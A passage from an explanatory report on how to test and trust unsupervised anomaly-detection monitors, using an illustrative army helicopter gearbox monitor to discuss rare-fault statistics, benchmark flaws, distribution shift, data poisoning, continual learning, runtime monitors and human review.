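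All these figures hold only if the faults are independent of one another and resemble the ones the fleet will meet. Ten recordings of one cracked gearbox do not count as ten faults, and 299 cracked gears provide little evidence about bearings. Engineers must also set the monitor's threshold before they look at the results. If they lower it until the monitor catches every known fault, they are certain to find no misses, so the formula no longer applies.

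### Why most alarms are false

Detection rates also leave out something a mechanic would very much like to know, which is how likely a fault is once the alarm has sounded. In the running example, the monitor flags 9 of the 10 faulty flights and about 1,000 of the 99,990 healthy ones. Of roughly 1,009 alarms, 9 are real:

$$\frac{9}{9 + 1000} \approx 0.9\%$$

The monitor is 90 times as likely to flag a faulty flight as a healthy one, but healthy flights outnumber faulty ones by almost 10,000 to one, so nearly all its alarms are false. Catching every fault would raise the share of real alarms only from 0.9 to 1 per cent. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.009 per cent.

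An alarm can still be useful because it raises the estimated chance of a fault from one in 10,000 to about one in 112. That may justify a quick look at the oil filter, but probably not stripping the gearbox every time. Mechanics may start to ignore the monitor after a long run of false alarms.

A monitor can look far better in a test than in service if faults are more common in the test. Suppose a supplier tests the monitor on 50 faulty and 50 healthy gearboxes, with the same illustrative error rates. On average, it flags 45 faulty gearboxes and 0.5 healthy ones, so about 99 per cent of its alarms are real. The supplier could report that figure honestly, yet fewer than 1 per cent of the alarms would be real in the army's service use. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, changes with the base rate of faults, whereas detection and false-alarm rates stay the same provided the cases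 are otherwise similar.

### Ways round the shortage

Engineers can create known faults by cutting a notch in a gear tooth or fitting a damaged bearing, then run the gearbox on a test rig. Preparing 29 such gearboxes would be expensive but possible. The results apply to the fleet only if a machined notch changes the gearbox's vibration much as a natural crack does, and if the rig vibrates like a helicopter in flight. Tests on deep notches support claims only about deep notches, but a useful monitor has to detect cracks while they are small.

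Simulation is much cheaper. Software can add a fault signature to thousands of healthy recordings, more than enough to satisfy the zero-failure formula, but the result would apply only to simulated faults. If the software represents a crack as a stronger tone from the gear teeth, the test shows that the monitor reacts to a stronger tone, and engineers still need other evidence that real cracks produce one. Neither seeded nor simulated faults include the kinds that nobody thought of.

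Where people understand the physics well, simulation can do more. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes tests of a model that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The notional requirement allows one failure in 10,000 approaches. By the zero-failure formula, supporting that with random testing would take almost 30,000 approaches without a failure. The team instead used Bayesian safety validation. This method runs the runway model on some simulated approaches, fits a simple statistical model of where failures occur, and uses that statistical model to choose further approaches that will locate the boundary between success and failure. It then estimates the overall failure rate from how often each condition should occur in operation.

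The team described each approach only by its distance to the runway and its angle of descent, and stopped the search early for the sake of the example. They estimated 5.8 failures per 1,000 approaches, 58 times the limit. One suggested remedy was to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway. Durand and colleagues also want flight tests to confirm the simulator's accuracy, since the estimate can be no better than the simulated pictures.

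The paper covers only supervised models. Its method suits runways because the exact position of a simulated runway is known. A gearbox version would need a simulator that produced realistic vibration for every relevant kind of damage. Another of the team's practices, using a separate certification team, transfers much more easily. The certification team keeps the test data from the developers and tells them only the general character of any failures, so that they cannot train the model on the test cases. The 3,488 real test images all came from nine flights, which shows that a large test set can contain few independent cases.

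Experts can also label cases afterwards, by opening a gearbox that the monitor flagged or reading the maintenance records of one that failed. This provides real faults from real aircraft, but it assumes that the experts can recognise an early crack and that faulty gearboxes reach them whether or not the monitor flagged them. If mechanics open only the gearboxes that the monitor or routine inspection flags, and inspection also misses the one fault that the monitor missed in the example, the records will show nine faults and nine alarms. The measured detection rate will then be 100 per cent.

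Opening a random sample of unflagged gearboxes would remove this bias, but it is a slow way to find missed faults. In the example, only one in about 99,000 flights without an alert has a fault. If mechanics stripped the gearbox after each of 1,000 such flights, they would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding a missed fault.

Bayesian methods reduce the number of new faults needed by counting earlier evidence. Engineers start with a probability distribution over the possible detection rates and update it after each test. If they first treat every detection rate as equally likely, catching 28 faults without a miss makes them 95 per cent sure that the rate exceeds 90 per cent. In an invented example, a similar monitor caught all 20 faults on an older helicopter. If the engineers give those cases full weight, they need only 8 new ones. If they count each old case as half a new one, they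 need 18.

Engineers must judge from their knowledge of the gearboxes whether evidence from the old helicopter deserves full weight, half weight or none, because the formula does not determine this. An optimistic engineer and a sceptical one can therefore both calculate correctly and still disagree about whether the test is finished. The method is still better than an informal feeling that the earlier success must count for something, because it makes the assumption explicit and allows an assurance case to show how the result changes with the weight.

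### What public benchmarks are worth

A supplier with few faults of its own may point to results on public test collections, or benchmarks. Researchers have doubted these for years. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular collections of time series, which are measurements in order of time, like a gearbox's vibration. They found four common flaws:

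- Many anomalies were trivially easy to find.
- Some series contained far too many anomalies. In a few from NASA, one continuous anomaly filled more than half the test data.
- Some labels were wrong. In one series from Yahoo, part of a flat line carried the anomaly label and another part of the same line did not.
- Anomalies tended to come near the end, as in records of machines that ran until they failed, so a detector could do well by always suspecting the last readings.

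Wu and Keogh tested whether anomalies were trivial to find by looking for them with a single line of basic code, such as one that flags any unusually large jump between neighbouring readings. These one-liners solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series, or 86.1 per cent. Wu and Keogh searched for settings that worked on each series, which an operator without labels could not do, so the one-liners are not a practical alternative to other detectors. But the experiment shows that a high score on this collection is poor evidence that a complicated model was necessary.

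Wu and Keogh offered a replacement, the UCR archive, which has 250 series with exactly one anomaly in each. Liu and Paparrizos, in *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), objected that real recordings often contain several anomalies and that many of the anomalies in the archive were artificial. They built a larger collection, TSB-AD, with 1,070 series from 40 datasets, and ran 40 detection algorithms on it. Simple statistical methods often beat neural networks, particularly on single-sensor data, although neural networks did better on data from several sensors.

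Four people checked the labels in TSB-AD with help from detection algorithms. For one part of the collection, they kept only series on which some detector had scored well. This is a reasonable way to remove bad labels, but it also tends to remove real anomalies that no existing detector can find, which are the faults a helicopter crew has most reason to fear. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) reports that, despite these checks, several datasets in TSB-AD, including Yahoo's, still have the old problems, and it leaves them out of its own tests.

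The way researchers score detectors has caused as much trouble as the data. A convention called point adjustment gives a detector credit for a whole anomalous stretch if it flags any reading within it. For example, a data set might contain 10,000 healthy readings and one fault lasting 500 readings. A detector that flags 1 per cent of readings at random would raise about 100 false alarms and almost certainly hit the fault at least once. Point adjustment would count its roughly five hits as 500, giving a precision of 83 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 score of 0.91. Without the adjustment, F1 would be about 0.02. When Liu and Paparrizos ranked random scores alongside 32 real detectors under point adjustment, the random scores came 26th, ahead of several real detectors. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) also found that guesswork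 could do fairly well under this and one other widely used measure.

Researchers have since proposed better measures. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether guesswork could still score well on them. The study compared guesses containing no information about the anomaly with the best of six real detectors on each UCR series. The table gives the share of series on which guesswork reached at least 90 per cent of that detector's score.

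| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 attempts | Best of 41 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (rewards alarms close in time to the anomaly) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC (ROC area with some tolerance in timing) | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR (precision-recall area with some tolerance in timing) | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The new measures work reasonably well when a developer makes one attempt and reports the result, but two of the three become unreliable if the developer tries many random seeds and reports the best. This happens because anomalies are rare. They made up 0.34 per cent of the readings in a typical UCR series, so a random ranking's ROC area varies widely around 0.5 and the best of many attempts can be high by luck. The precision of random guesses stays close to 0.34 per cent, so luck can raise it only a little. The precision-recall measures were also hard to inflate this way on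 nearly all the other collections. A buyer should therefore ask for precision-recall results and the number of runs the supplier made.

A ranking of detectors can be unreliable even when the measure used to score them is sound. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Kammler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a deliberately crude detector that counts how many of a case's measurements fall in the lowest or highest 5 per cent of the training data. On ADBench, a well-known collection of datasets, it came second of five detectors, ahead of two much more elaborate methods, though the differences among the five were not statistically significant. Yet it cannot find an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because no single measurement there is extreme. Röchner and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare detectors within groups of similar applications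 instead of averaging over unrelated ones.

Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, measured how much rankings change with the way algorithms are compared. They ran seven fairly simple algorithms on a pool of 690 datasets and varied the choice of datasets, the algorithms' settings, the performance measure and the random seed. Five of the algorithms each came first in more than 10 per cent of the comparisons. A researcher who wanted a particular one of these five to win would have needed to try at most eight random comparisons. Of the two weak algorithms, one came first once in 1,016 comparisons and the other never did. A benchmark can therefore identify a bad detector even when it cannot identify the best one. Klüttermann and colleagues recommend using at least 200 datasets to compare algorithms.

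They also found that random seeds had little effect, which seems to contradict Lyu. But they normally ranked algorithms over 100 datasets at a time, so lucky and unlucky runs evened out, while Lyu looked at individual series. An army that tests a monitor on one type of gearbox is in a situation closer to Lyu's.

These benchmarks differ from a helicopter fleet in two further ways. First, few of them contain real machine faults. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) reports that one overview of time-series collections listed only four that were not synthetic. *EngineAD* (2026) introduces real data on faults in vehicle engines because most existing collections come from generic industrial processes, artificial faults or test rigs. Second, Liu and Paparrizos treat the choice of threshold as a separate problem, so they either average over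 all thresholds or use the correct labels to pick the best one, whereas an army has to choose a threshold before it has those labels.

The training data raise a similar issue. Park and Kang (2026) report in *PaAno* that their small neural network beat much larger ones on TSB-AD, which is encouraging for aircraft with limited computing power, but their method assumes that every training example is normal. People building a benchmark can ensure this fairly well, but an army could confirm it only by opening the gearboxes.

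### Bounds on performance with new data

Mathematics offers another route, which seems at first to avoid the need for a large test set. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data that engineers used to measure it. Suppose training chooses one model from *M* candidates, and the engineers count its errors on *n* independent cases. With probability at least 1 − δ,

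$$\text{true error} \le \text{measured error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The last term is an allowance for luck. It grows with the number of candidate models, because one of many may fit the data by chance, and shrinks as the number of cases increases. With a million candidates, 100,000 flights and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.9 percentage points. The bound holds even if engineers use the training data for the measurement, which makes it attractive where data are scarce. Aviation regulators have shown interest in such bounds for supervised models.

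This simple version works poorly for large neural networks. A network with a million adjustable numbers of 32 bits each could take 2 to the power of 32 million forms. With 100,000 flights, the allowance comes to about 10.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is true but gives no information. Mathematicians have derived tighter bounds for some networks, but these usually require extra assumptions or more complicated calculations.

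Even with tighter mathematics, engineers could not bound how often an unsupervised monitor misses faults, because the formula needs an error they can count, and they cannot count missed faults without labels. They can measure reconstruction error, cap it so that the formula applies, and prove that the monitor will rebuild new flights almost as well as it rebuilt the old ones. But in the earlier two-reading example, the autoencoder rebuilt the flight with the cracked gear better than a healthy flight in bumpy air, so the monitor would miss the crack even though the proof held.

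Even with labels, a bound on the overall error would be of little use, because faults are so rare that a monitor that never sounds would meet almost any such bound. Engineers need a bound on the miss rate among faulty flights, for which *n* is the number of known faults, 10. The allowance for luck is then 39 percentage points for a single finished model, and larger if training selected the model from several. The false-alarm rate is easier to bound, because that requires only flights that are almost all healthy. All of these bounds hold only if the new flights come from the same distribution as the old ones.

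### The US Army's safety score

Engineers at the US Army's Armaments Center have supported research on a measure that gives different errors different weights. The motive is sensible. Common measures such as precision and F1 put less emphasis on missed cases, as *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms* points out, and a missed case may be the one that kills somebody. Salman, Ghubaish and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Score as an Evaluation Metric for Machine Learning Models*, first proposed the measure for detecting network intrusions. Werner, Schumeg and colleagues, in *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models* (2024), suggest it for weapons and other armaments:

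$$\text{safety score} = \frac{w_{tp}\,tp + w_{tn}\,tn}{w_{tp}\,tp + w_{tn}\,tn + w_{fp}\,fp + w_{fn}\,fn}$$

Here *tp* counts true positives (real faults flagged), *tn* true negatives (healthy flights not flagged), *fp* false alarms and *fn* missed faults. Each *w* weights one outcome by its consequences. If all the weights are equal, the score is ordinary accuracy. In the original proposal, experts estimate how serious the consequences are. Werner and colleagues would rather derive this from the severity categories in MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, or from an Army system's own definitions of failure.

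Converting a category such as "critical" into a number still takes judgement. Petty (2025), in *Two Quantitative Methods for Measuring and Comparing the Performance of Binary Classifiers*, offers a notional set of weights: 0.90 for a false positive, 0.09 for a false negative, 0.009 for a true positive and 0.001 for a true negative. That order could suit a weapon that might fire at something harmless. For a gearbox monitor the missed fault is the catastrophe, so the calculation below exchanges the two largest weights. The example monitor has *tp* = 9, *fn* = 1, *fp* = 1,000 and *tn* = 98,990:

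$$\frac{0.009 \times 9 + 0.001 \times 98{,}990}{0.009 \times 9 + 0.001 \times 98{,}990 + 0.09 \times 1{,}000 + 0.90 \times 1} \approx 0.52$$

The next table compares this with a monitor that never raises an alarm, first using these weights and then using weights that count a missed fault 1,000 times as heavily as a false alarm.

| Illustrative monitor | A miss costs 10 false alarms | A miss costs 1,000 false alarms |
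|---|---|---|
| Flags 9 of 10 faults, with 1,000 false alarms | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Never sounds | 0.92 | 0.10 |

With the first set of weights, a monitor that does nothing scores better than the working monitor, because the working monitor raises about 110 false alarms for every fault it catches and the weights treat a catch as worth only 10 false alarms. The choice of weights can therefore settle the comparison before anyone tests a monitor. Oddly, a higher "cost" for correct results also raises the score. If that cost is zero, every monitor that makes any error scores zero. Petty notes that zero costs can make the score uninformative.

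Petty also points out that a score from one test set does not describe performance at other base rates, and rewrites the formula to include the base rate. With *p* now standing for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the counts become proportions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{w_{tp}\,p(1-m) + w_{tn}(1-p)(1-f)}{w_{tp}\,p(1-m) + w_{tn}(1-p)(1-f) + w_{fp}(1-p)f + w_{fn}\,p\,m}$$

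This correction makes a large difference. With the first set of weights, the example monitor scores 0.52 in the fleet but only 0.09 on a test set that is half faulty, although its error rates are the same in both. Petty also recommends cost curves, which plot a detector's expected cost over a range of base rates and costs. These would help an army that is unsure how common gearbox faults are.

Both methods still need *m*, the miss rate, which engineers can calculate only from cases known to be faulty, so an army with no confirmed faults could not calculate the safety score. Schumeg and Werner (2023), in the slides *Summary of DEVCOM AC Work on Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, list the score among the products of the Army's research and warn that data sets may be too sparse to meet requirements. In the example, the monitor detects 9 of 10 known faults, which is compatible with a true detection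 rate as low as 61 per cent. At that rate, with one miss weighted the same as 1,000 false alarms, the monitor's score falls from 0.36 to 0.18.

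## New terrain, hostile interference and monitoring in the field

A test shows how a monitor behaves on data like the test data, which engineers collect from particular aircraft in particular places and periods. The army then sends the equipment somewhere else, often at short notice and against an enemy who wants it to fail. The monitor's error rates can change a great deal even if its software stays the same. Field data also have no labels, so if the army sees more or fewer alarms than it expected, it may not know whether the gearboxes have changed or only their surroundings.

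### From a temperate base to the desert

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Suppose the army trains its gearbox monitor on data from a temperate base and then sends some helicopters to a desert. Heat thins the oil, dust wears the rotor blades, and crews carry heavier loads, so a healthy gearbox vibrates differently.

Invented numbers can illustrate this, with the tone of the gear teeth from the earlier example as the anomaly score. Healthy flights at home have a mean tone of 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 8.33 flags 1 per cent of them. If faults add 3.6 to the tone by the time mechanics need a warning, the monitor catches 90 per cent of them.

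| Illustrative conditions | Threshold | Healthy flights flagged | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperate base | 8.33 | 1% | 90% |
| Desert that raises every tone by 1.5 | 8.33 (old) | 20% | over 99% |
| The same desert after retuning | 9.83 | 1% | 90% |
| Desert that also doubles the spread of tones | 8.33 (old) | 34% | 92% |
| The same desert after retuning | 12.15 | 1% | 30% |

In 10,000 desert flights, a 20 per cent false-alarm rate would mean about 2,000 false alarms for, on average, one fault. Mechanics could not handle that many false alarms, so engineers would probably raise the threshold until only 1 per cent of desert flights set off an alarm. Whether this is safe depends on how the desert has changed the readings. If it has added the same amount to every flight, the retuned monitor misses 10 per cent of faults, as it did at home. If dust and varying loads have also made healthy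 flights differ more from one another, it misses 70 per cent, even though the false-alarm rate is still 1 per cent. Engineers could see the wider spread in the readings, but they would need known faults from the desert to measure how many more faults the monitor misses as a result.

In *Renormaly*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this for features that a vision model extracts from images. A shift destroys no information about defects if it acts in the same reversible way on every image, but it can destroy some if it varies from image to image along the direction that separates defective items from normal ones.

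### How much accuracy detectors lose

Cao and colleagues also measured which kind of shift occurs in practice, using photographs of manufactured goods under real changes of lighting, background and viewpoint. They tested simple detectors built on four pretrained vision models. In the conditions where a detector clearly got worse, the average loss in the area under the ROC curve ranged from 20 to 45 points out of 100, depending on the pretrained model. Giving each detector 16 images of normal items from the new conditions, and changing nothing else, typically recovered more than 90 per cent of the loss. So in most of these cases the detectors could still distinguish defects, but their standard of normality was out of date, as in the milder of the two deserts.

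This is encouraging for an army, but the 16 images had to show items that someone had verified as normal. The helicopter equivalent would be data from desert flights by helicopters whose gearboxes mechanics had confirmed to be sound.

The loss can be worse when the machine itself is under a heavier load. Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction*, tested monitors on a laboratory electric motor with one broken rotor bar. When the training data covered all five load levels, the best single-sensor autoencoder had an ROC area of 0.98 at 75 per cent load and 0.68 at full load. With training data from only an idle motor and 25 per cent load, those figures fell to 0.43 and 0.24, both worse than guessing. At full load, a healthy motor usually scored as more anomalous than the broken one,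 so retuning the threshold would have helped little.

Jensen and colleagues reduced the loss by training a network to predict each sensor's signal from the other sensors' signals. This gave areas of 0.87 and 0.61 at the two unfamiliar loads, though the result at full load is still poor. The relation between current and vibration apparently changes less with load than either signal does alone.

Scores in familiar conditions are also a poor guide to which detector will cope best with new ones. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) studied detectors that look for missing or wrongly combined parts in photographs of products. They dimmed or zoomed out most of the test pictures, which changes none of the parts. Two of the strongest detectors fell from areas of 0.98 and 0.96 to 0.68 and 0.62. A classifier the researchers trained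 on normal pictures and artificially edited defects started lower, at 0.93, but lost less than one point, even though its training included no dimmed or zoomed-out pictures. However, somebody had to describe each product so that a language model could propose the defects, and the approach may do less well on defects the model did not propose. The shifts were also artificial, and the paper makes no claim about real ones.

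The closest case to a helicopter is a small drone. In *Unsupervised Maneuver-Aware Acoustic Fault Detection for Autonomous Drones*, Ali, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a microphone on top of the aircraft to listen for damaged propellers and motors. A healthy drone that is turning can sound like a faulty one flying straight, and an ordinary autoencoder reached an ROC area of only 0.56. Giving the network the drone's type and direction of flight raised this to 0.83, and also removing background noise raised it to 0.88. Removing noise alone gave only 0.59. An army could do something similar cheaply, because a helicopter already records its speed, torque and altitude.

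The drone study also casts doubt on how well engineers can control false alarms using healthy data alone. Ali and colleagues set the threshold so that 5 per cent of held-out healthy recordings would exceed it. Although the evaluation recordings came from the same three types of drone, the full system flagged almost 30 per cent of their healthy segments, along with 91 per cent of the faulty ones. *RankShift* (2026) describes the opposite problem in the later half of a computer system's log. The detector's ROC area was 0.98, but it caught only 21 per cent of the anomalies at a threshold meant to allow 5 per cent false alarms.

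### Tampering and disguise

An enemy can cause a shift on purpose. Shipp and colleagues describe two broad ways of attacking an anomaly detector. In a poisoning attack, the enemy interferes with the training data so that the model's range of normal behaviour widens to include hostile activity. In an evasion attack, the enemy makes hostile activity resemble what the model already treats as normal. Poisoning can happen without any special effort, because if an intruder is already on a network when the defenders record its normal traffic, the intruder's traffic becomes part of the baseline.

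Missing labels make poisoning harder to notice. In a labelled collection, a reviewer can compare each picture with its label, and a tank labelled as a lorry stands out. With unlabelled data, the reviewer has no label to check against. The usual signs of good training do not reveal the poisoning, because a model that has learned to treat hostile traffic as normal fits its data well and raises fewer alarms than before. A test set drawn from the same records does not help either, because it contains the same hostile traffic. Labels do not protect against all poisoning, however, and Shipp and colleagues list attacks on supervised learning that leave every label correct.

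A system's exposure to hostile interference depends on who produces its data. An enemy would need access to the aircraft or the maintenance records to poison a gearbox monitor. Network traffic, radio signals and satellite images come from surroundings the enemy partly controls, so it can influence them without breaking into anything. The enemy may also want to cause false alarms rather than missed detections, since operators have little use for a detector that sounds constantly.

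Shipp and colleagues recommend recording where data came from and who handled them, and protecting every stage from collection to deployment. When their paper appeared in 2020, most research dealt only with defending the finished model. They also report that most defences that worked well for images and spam filters had limited success in network defence. Progress since then is hard to judge from public sources. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss, argues that methods proven in cars and factories still need validation under hostile conditions. It proposes an open benchmark for robustness, but only for 2027 to 2029.

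### Should the model keep learning?

A frozen model keeps the settings it had when engineers tested it, so the test evidence still describes the software in use. But it also keeps comparing desert flights with temperate ones. Sofia and colleagues point out that armed forces buy platforms on a timescale of decades, whereas the AI models on board may need to change within days or hours. A model that learns from each new flight would adjust to the desert by itself.

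A monitor that keeps learning may also adjust to a fault. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a crack raises the tone of the gear teeth by 0.02 per flight. With the frozen threshold of 8.33, the average tone passes the threshold after about 117 flights. A monitor that keeps learning might compare each flight with the average of the same helicopter's previous 50 flights and sound an alarm when the difference exceeds 2.33. That average lags by about 25 flights, so the difference stays near 0.5 however large the crack becomes. The tone would have to rise more than four times as fast for the typical difference to reach the alarm level.

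A change detector that updates its baseline every day could miss a slow enemy build-up, just as a helicopter monitor that does so could miss a slowly growing gearbox crack. Shipp and colleagues warn that continuously trained models are open to "boiling frog" attacks, in which an enemy alters the data so gradually that no single change triggers an alert. Comparing each helicopter with the whole fleet would stop one cracked gearbox from shifting its own baseline, but would not help if the change affected the whole fleet.

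Some researchers try to limit what the model can adapt to. In a common form of test-time adaptation (adjustment during use), software recalculates the average and spread of the data for every new batch, so a batch full of faulty readings sets its own standard of normality. Sun, Ammann and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, separate the inputs into control variables, which operators or control systems set, and sensor measurements, which show how the machine responds. They freeze the autoencoder and train a small additional network on a few healthy samples from the new machine. This network corrects the autoencoder's output when the control variables change but does not adapt to the sensor measurements, so it is less likely to learn a leaking seal as normal.

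The method detected faults in data from in-service industrial pumps better than other forms of adaptation did. In a later paper with the same title, Sun and Fink (2025) use a different adaptation strategy for each kind of input and report improvements in two more case studies. Both versions assume that the first data from a new machine come from healthy operation and that a change in the controls is not itself a symptom of a fault. The second assumption would fail if a pilot reduced power because the gearbox felt rough.

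Jensen and colleagues adapt the alarm threshold instead of the network. Even with three of the five loads missing from training, their monitor flagged 92 per cent of the readings from the motor with one broken bar. But their test sequences began with healthy data, which gave the threshold a sound starting point. The threshold would lack that starting point on a helicopter that arrived in the desert with a gear already cracked.

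Engineers could also monitor the model as it adapts. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) proposes an alarm that detects worsening performance without labels. According to the paper, the alarm may come too late in applications where a late warning does much more harm than a false one. Gearboxes are one such application. Confirming the method's main assumption also requires labelled data.

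A more cautious approach is to freeze the model in the field and have engineers update it at intervals. Before each update, mechanics would confirm the condition of some gearboxes, and engineers would run the new version on stored recordings of known faults. This is slower, and every version needs its own evidence, but it gives people a chance to notice a gradual change before the model classifies it as normal.

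### Has the helicopter left its tested conditions?

Software may be able to warn that the old evidence no longer applies, even if nobody can measure a monitor's accuracy in the desert. A system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions for which engineers have designed and tested it. A runtime monitor checks during use whether the inputs are still within that domain. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), a report by the EU's aviation regulator EASA and the company Daedalean, discusses two kinds of runtime monitor.

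The simpler kind checks a list of operating parameters against their permitted ranges. For a camera, these might include brightness, contrast and the amount of texture in the picture; for a gearbox, air temperature, torque and altitude. A value outside its range shows that the system has left its domain, but the system can also leave its domain while every listed value stays in range. The list may omit a relevant condition, such as dust, or a helicopter may fly in hot air, at high altitude and with a heavy load all at once when the tests covered each condition separately. Preprocessing can also hide a problem. Cima and colleagues give the example of software that brightens a dark picture, which returns the brightness to its normal range even though the picture may still lack detail.

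The other kind of runtime monitor learns from the training data what familiar inputs look like, often with an autoencoder, so it can respond to changes that nobody listed in advance. This is useful for images, because a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and no engineer could write a sensible range for each.

The desert and a new type of crack both make a gearbox's vibration unfamiliar. A learned runtime monitor that uses the same vibration data as the unsupervised gearbox monitor cannot tell them apart, so it may report that a flight is outside the domain just when a new fault appears. An army that disregarded the gearbox monitor on such flights would lose the alarms it most needed. The runtime monitor should therefore check the conditions of the flight, such as temperature and torque, and leave the gearbox's response to the gearbox monitor.

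Learned monitors also have a mixed record. *MOOD* (2026) tested them on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every unsupervised detector's median result was within 0.01 of chance. Supervised detectors were close to perfect in some of the same settings, so the information needed for detection was present in those settings, but the unsupervised detectors failed to use it. Materials data differ greatly from gearbox data, and detectors often do much better on standard image collections, but the result is a reason to test a runtime monitor on the actual application.

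### What normal data alone can teach

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when an algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to separate familiar from novel cases. They call this task learnable for a given set of possible situations if a single algorithm, given enough familiar data, can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable performance in every situation in the set. They prove that the task is not learnable if the set includes every possible situation, because novel data may then overlap with familiar data.

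A simplified gearbox example shows why. Suppose steep turns make up 5 per cent of healthy flights. If half of all future flights are faulty and every fault looks exactly like a steep turn, the best rule is to flag steep turns. If faults instead look like nothing in the healthy data, the best rule is not to flag them. The healthy training flights are identical in both cases, so any rule the algorithm learns from them will be clearly worse than the best one in at least one case, however many healthy flights are added.

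Fang and colleagues also prove that learning to detect novel data can be impossible even when it never overlaps with familiar data. They find that the task can be learned under some conditions, for instance when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They use a looser definition, under which a task is learnable if the algorithm eventually stops with a good detector, even if the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown situation and can't be stated in advance. Even then, it isn't enough that familiar and novel data don't overlap, but the task becomes learnable if the gap between them is of at least a fixed size. If engineers can also limit how widely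 the familiar data spread, they can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

It is reasonable to assume a gap for a broken sensor, or perhaps a very different climate, but not for a new crack, which hardly changes the vibration at first. The theorems therefore make a monitor that recognises unfamiliar conditions more plausible than one that recognises every early fault, but they do not show that either will work on a particular helicopter.

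### Physical limits and independent sensors

A learned runtime monitor is itself an unsupervised model. It needs test evidence, has its own operational design domain, and can go wrong when conditions change, so one might want another monitor to check it, and so on. Cima and colleagues raise a related objection to surrounding an untrusted system with a trusted monitor. The monitor may need to be as complex as the system it checks in order to recognise danger, which would make it at least as hard to guarantee. They suggest that putting that complexity into the main system would probably be more reliable.

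The usual reply is that the final check need not use machine learning. A thermometer or a torque limit does not depend on training data, and engineers can calibrate it with ordinary methods. Cima and colleagues describe an experimental system in which a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A separate monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far from the centreline, or if the output of a conventional vision program differs from the network's. An autoencoder also checks for unfamiliar images, but its designers did not trust it to enforce safety.

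The gearbox has similar checks. Limits on oil temperature and pressure apply in any climate, and a magnetic plug in the oil can collect metal particles whether or not the vibration looks normal. These checks end the regress only for dangers that a simple instrument can measure. A crack may shed little metal until late in its growth, so the plug may not reveal it early. No gauge measures an intruder's intentions or distinguishes a military build-up from ordinary traffic. In war, a sensor meant to be independent may not be, because an enemy who jams satellite navigation can disable the check just when the aircraft needs it.

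A warning also has to lead to a safe action. The taxiing aircraft can brake, but Cima and colleagues note that standing still on a runway may be dangerous. A safe action is easier to find for a gearbox monitor if the army keeps the earlier rule that the monitor can only add inspections. When the runtime monitor reports unfamiliar conditions, the mechanic's display can show that no valid reading exists, and routine inspection continues. The helicopters lose the gearbox monitor's benefit while they stay outside the tested conditions. In the illustrative fleet, routine inspection alone finds only 5 of the 10 faults, so the army would need either more frequent inspections in the desert or enough verified desert data to extend the domain.

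## What a human check catches and misses

A trained reviewer can notice only some kinds of mistake in a model's output, and an unsupervised system gives the reviewer little information for finding them. Human review is still a common answer to doubts about the software, because nobody has to act on the output directly. A mechanic can decide whether to open the gearbox, and an analyst can decide whether a change in the imagery is worth reporting.

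### What the reviewer receives

A supervised system might report a cracked tooth on a particular gear, and a mechanic can inspect that gear to see whether the report is wrong. An unsupervised monitor might report only an anomaly score of 25, which means that the flight was unusual. The cause could be a cracked gear or a steep turn flown by the crew. A mechanic who opens the gearbox and finds no damage has therefore not shown that the monitor malfunctioned, and has learnt little about how to respond to the next score of 25.

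Clusters are similarly hard to check, because a group number alone gives an analyst nothing to judge as right or wrong. A highlighted signal is more useful because it shows the mechanic which measurement raised the score.

Experience of human error is not much help either. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, argue that models learn statistical patterns rather than causes, so they can make mistakes with high confidence that look nonsensical to people. They also show how small error rates add up. If a visual inspection model is right on 95 per cent of images and an item takes 30 images, the chance of at least one mistake per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 per cent. By the same arithmetic, which assumes independent errors, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per flight gives a sound gearbox about a 40 per cent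 chance of at least one false alarm in 50 flights.

### Warnings that never came, and warnings that came too often

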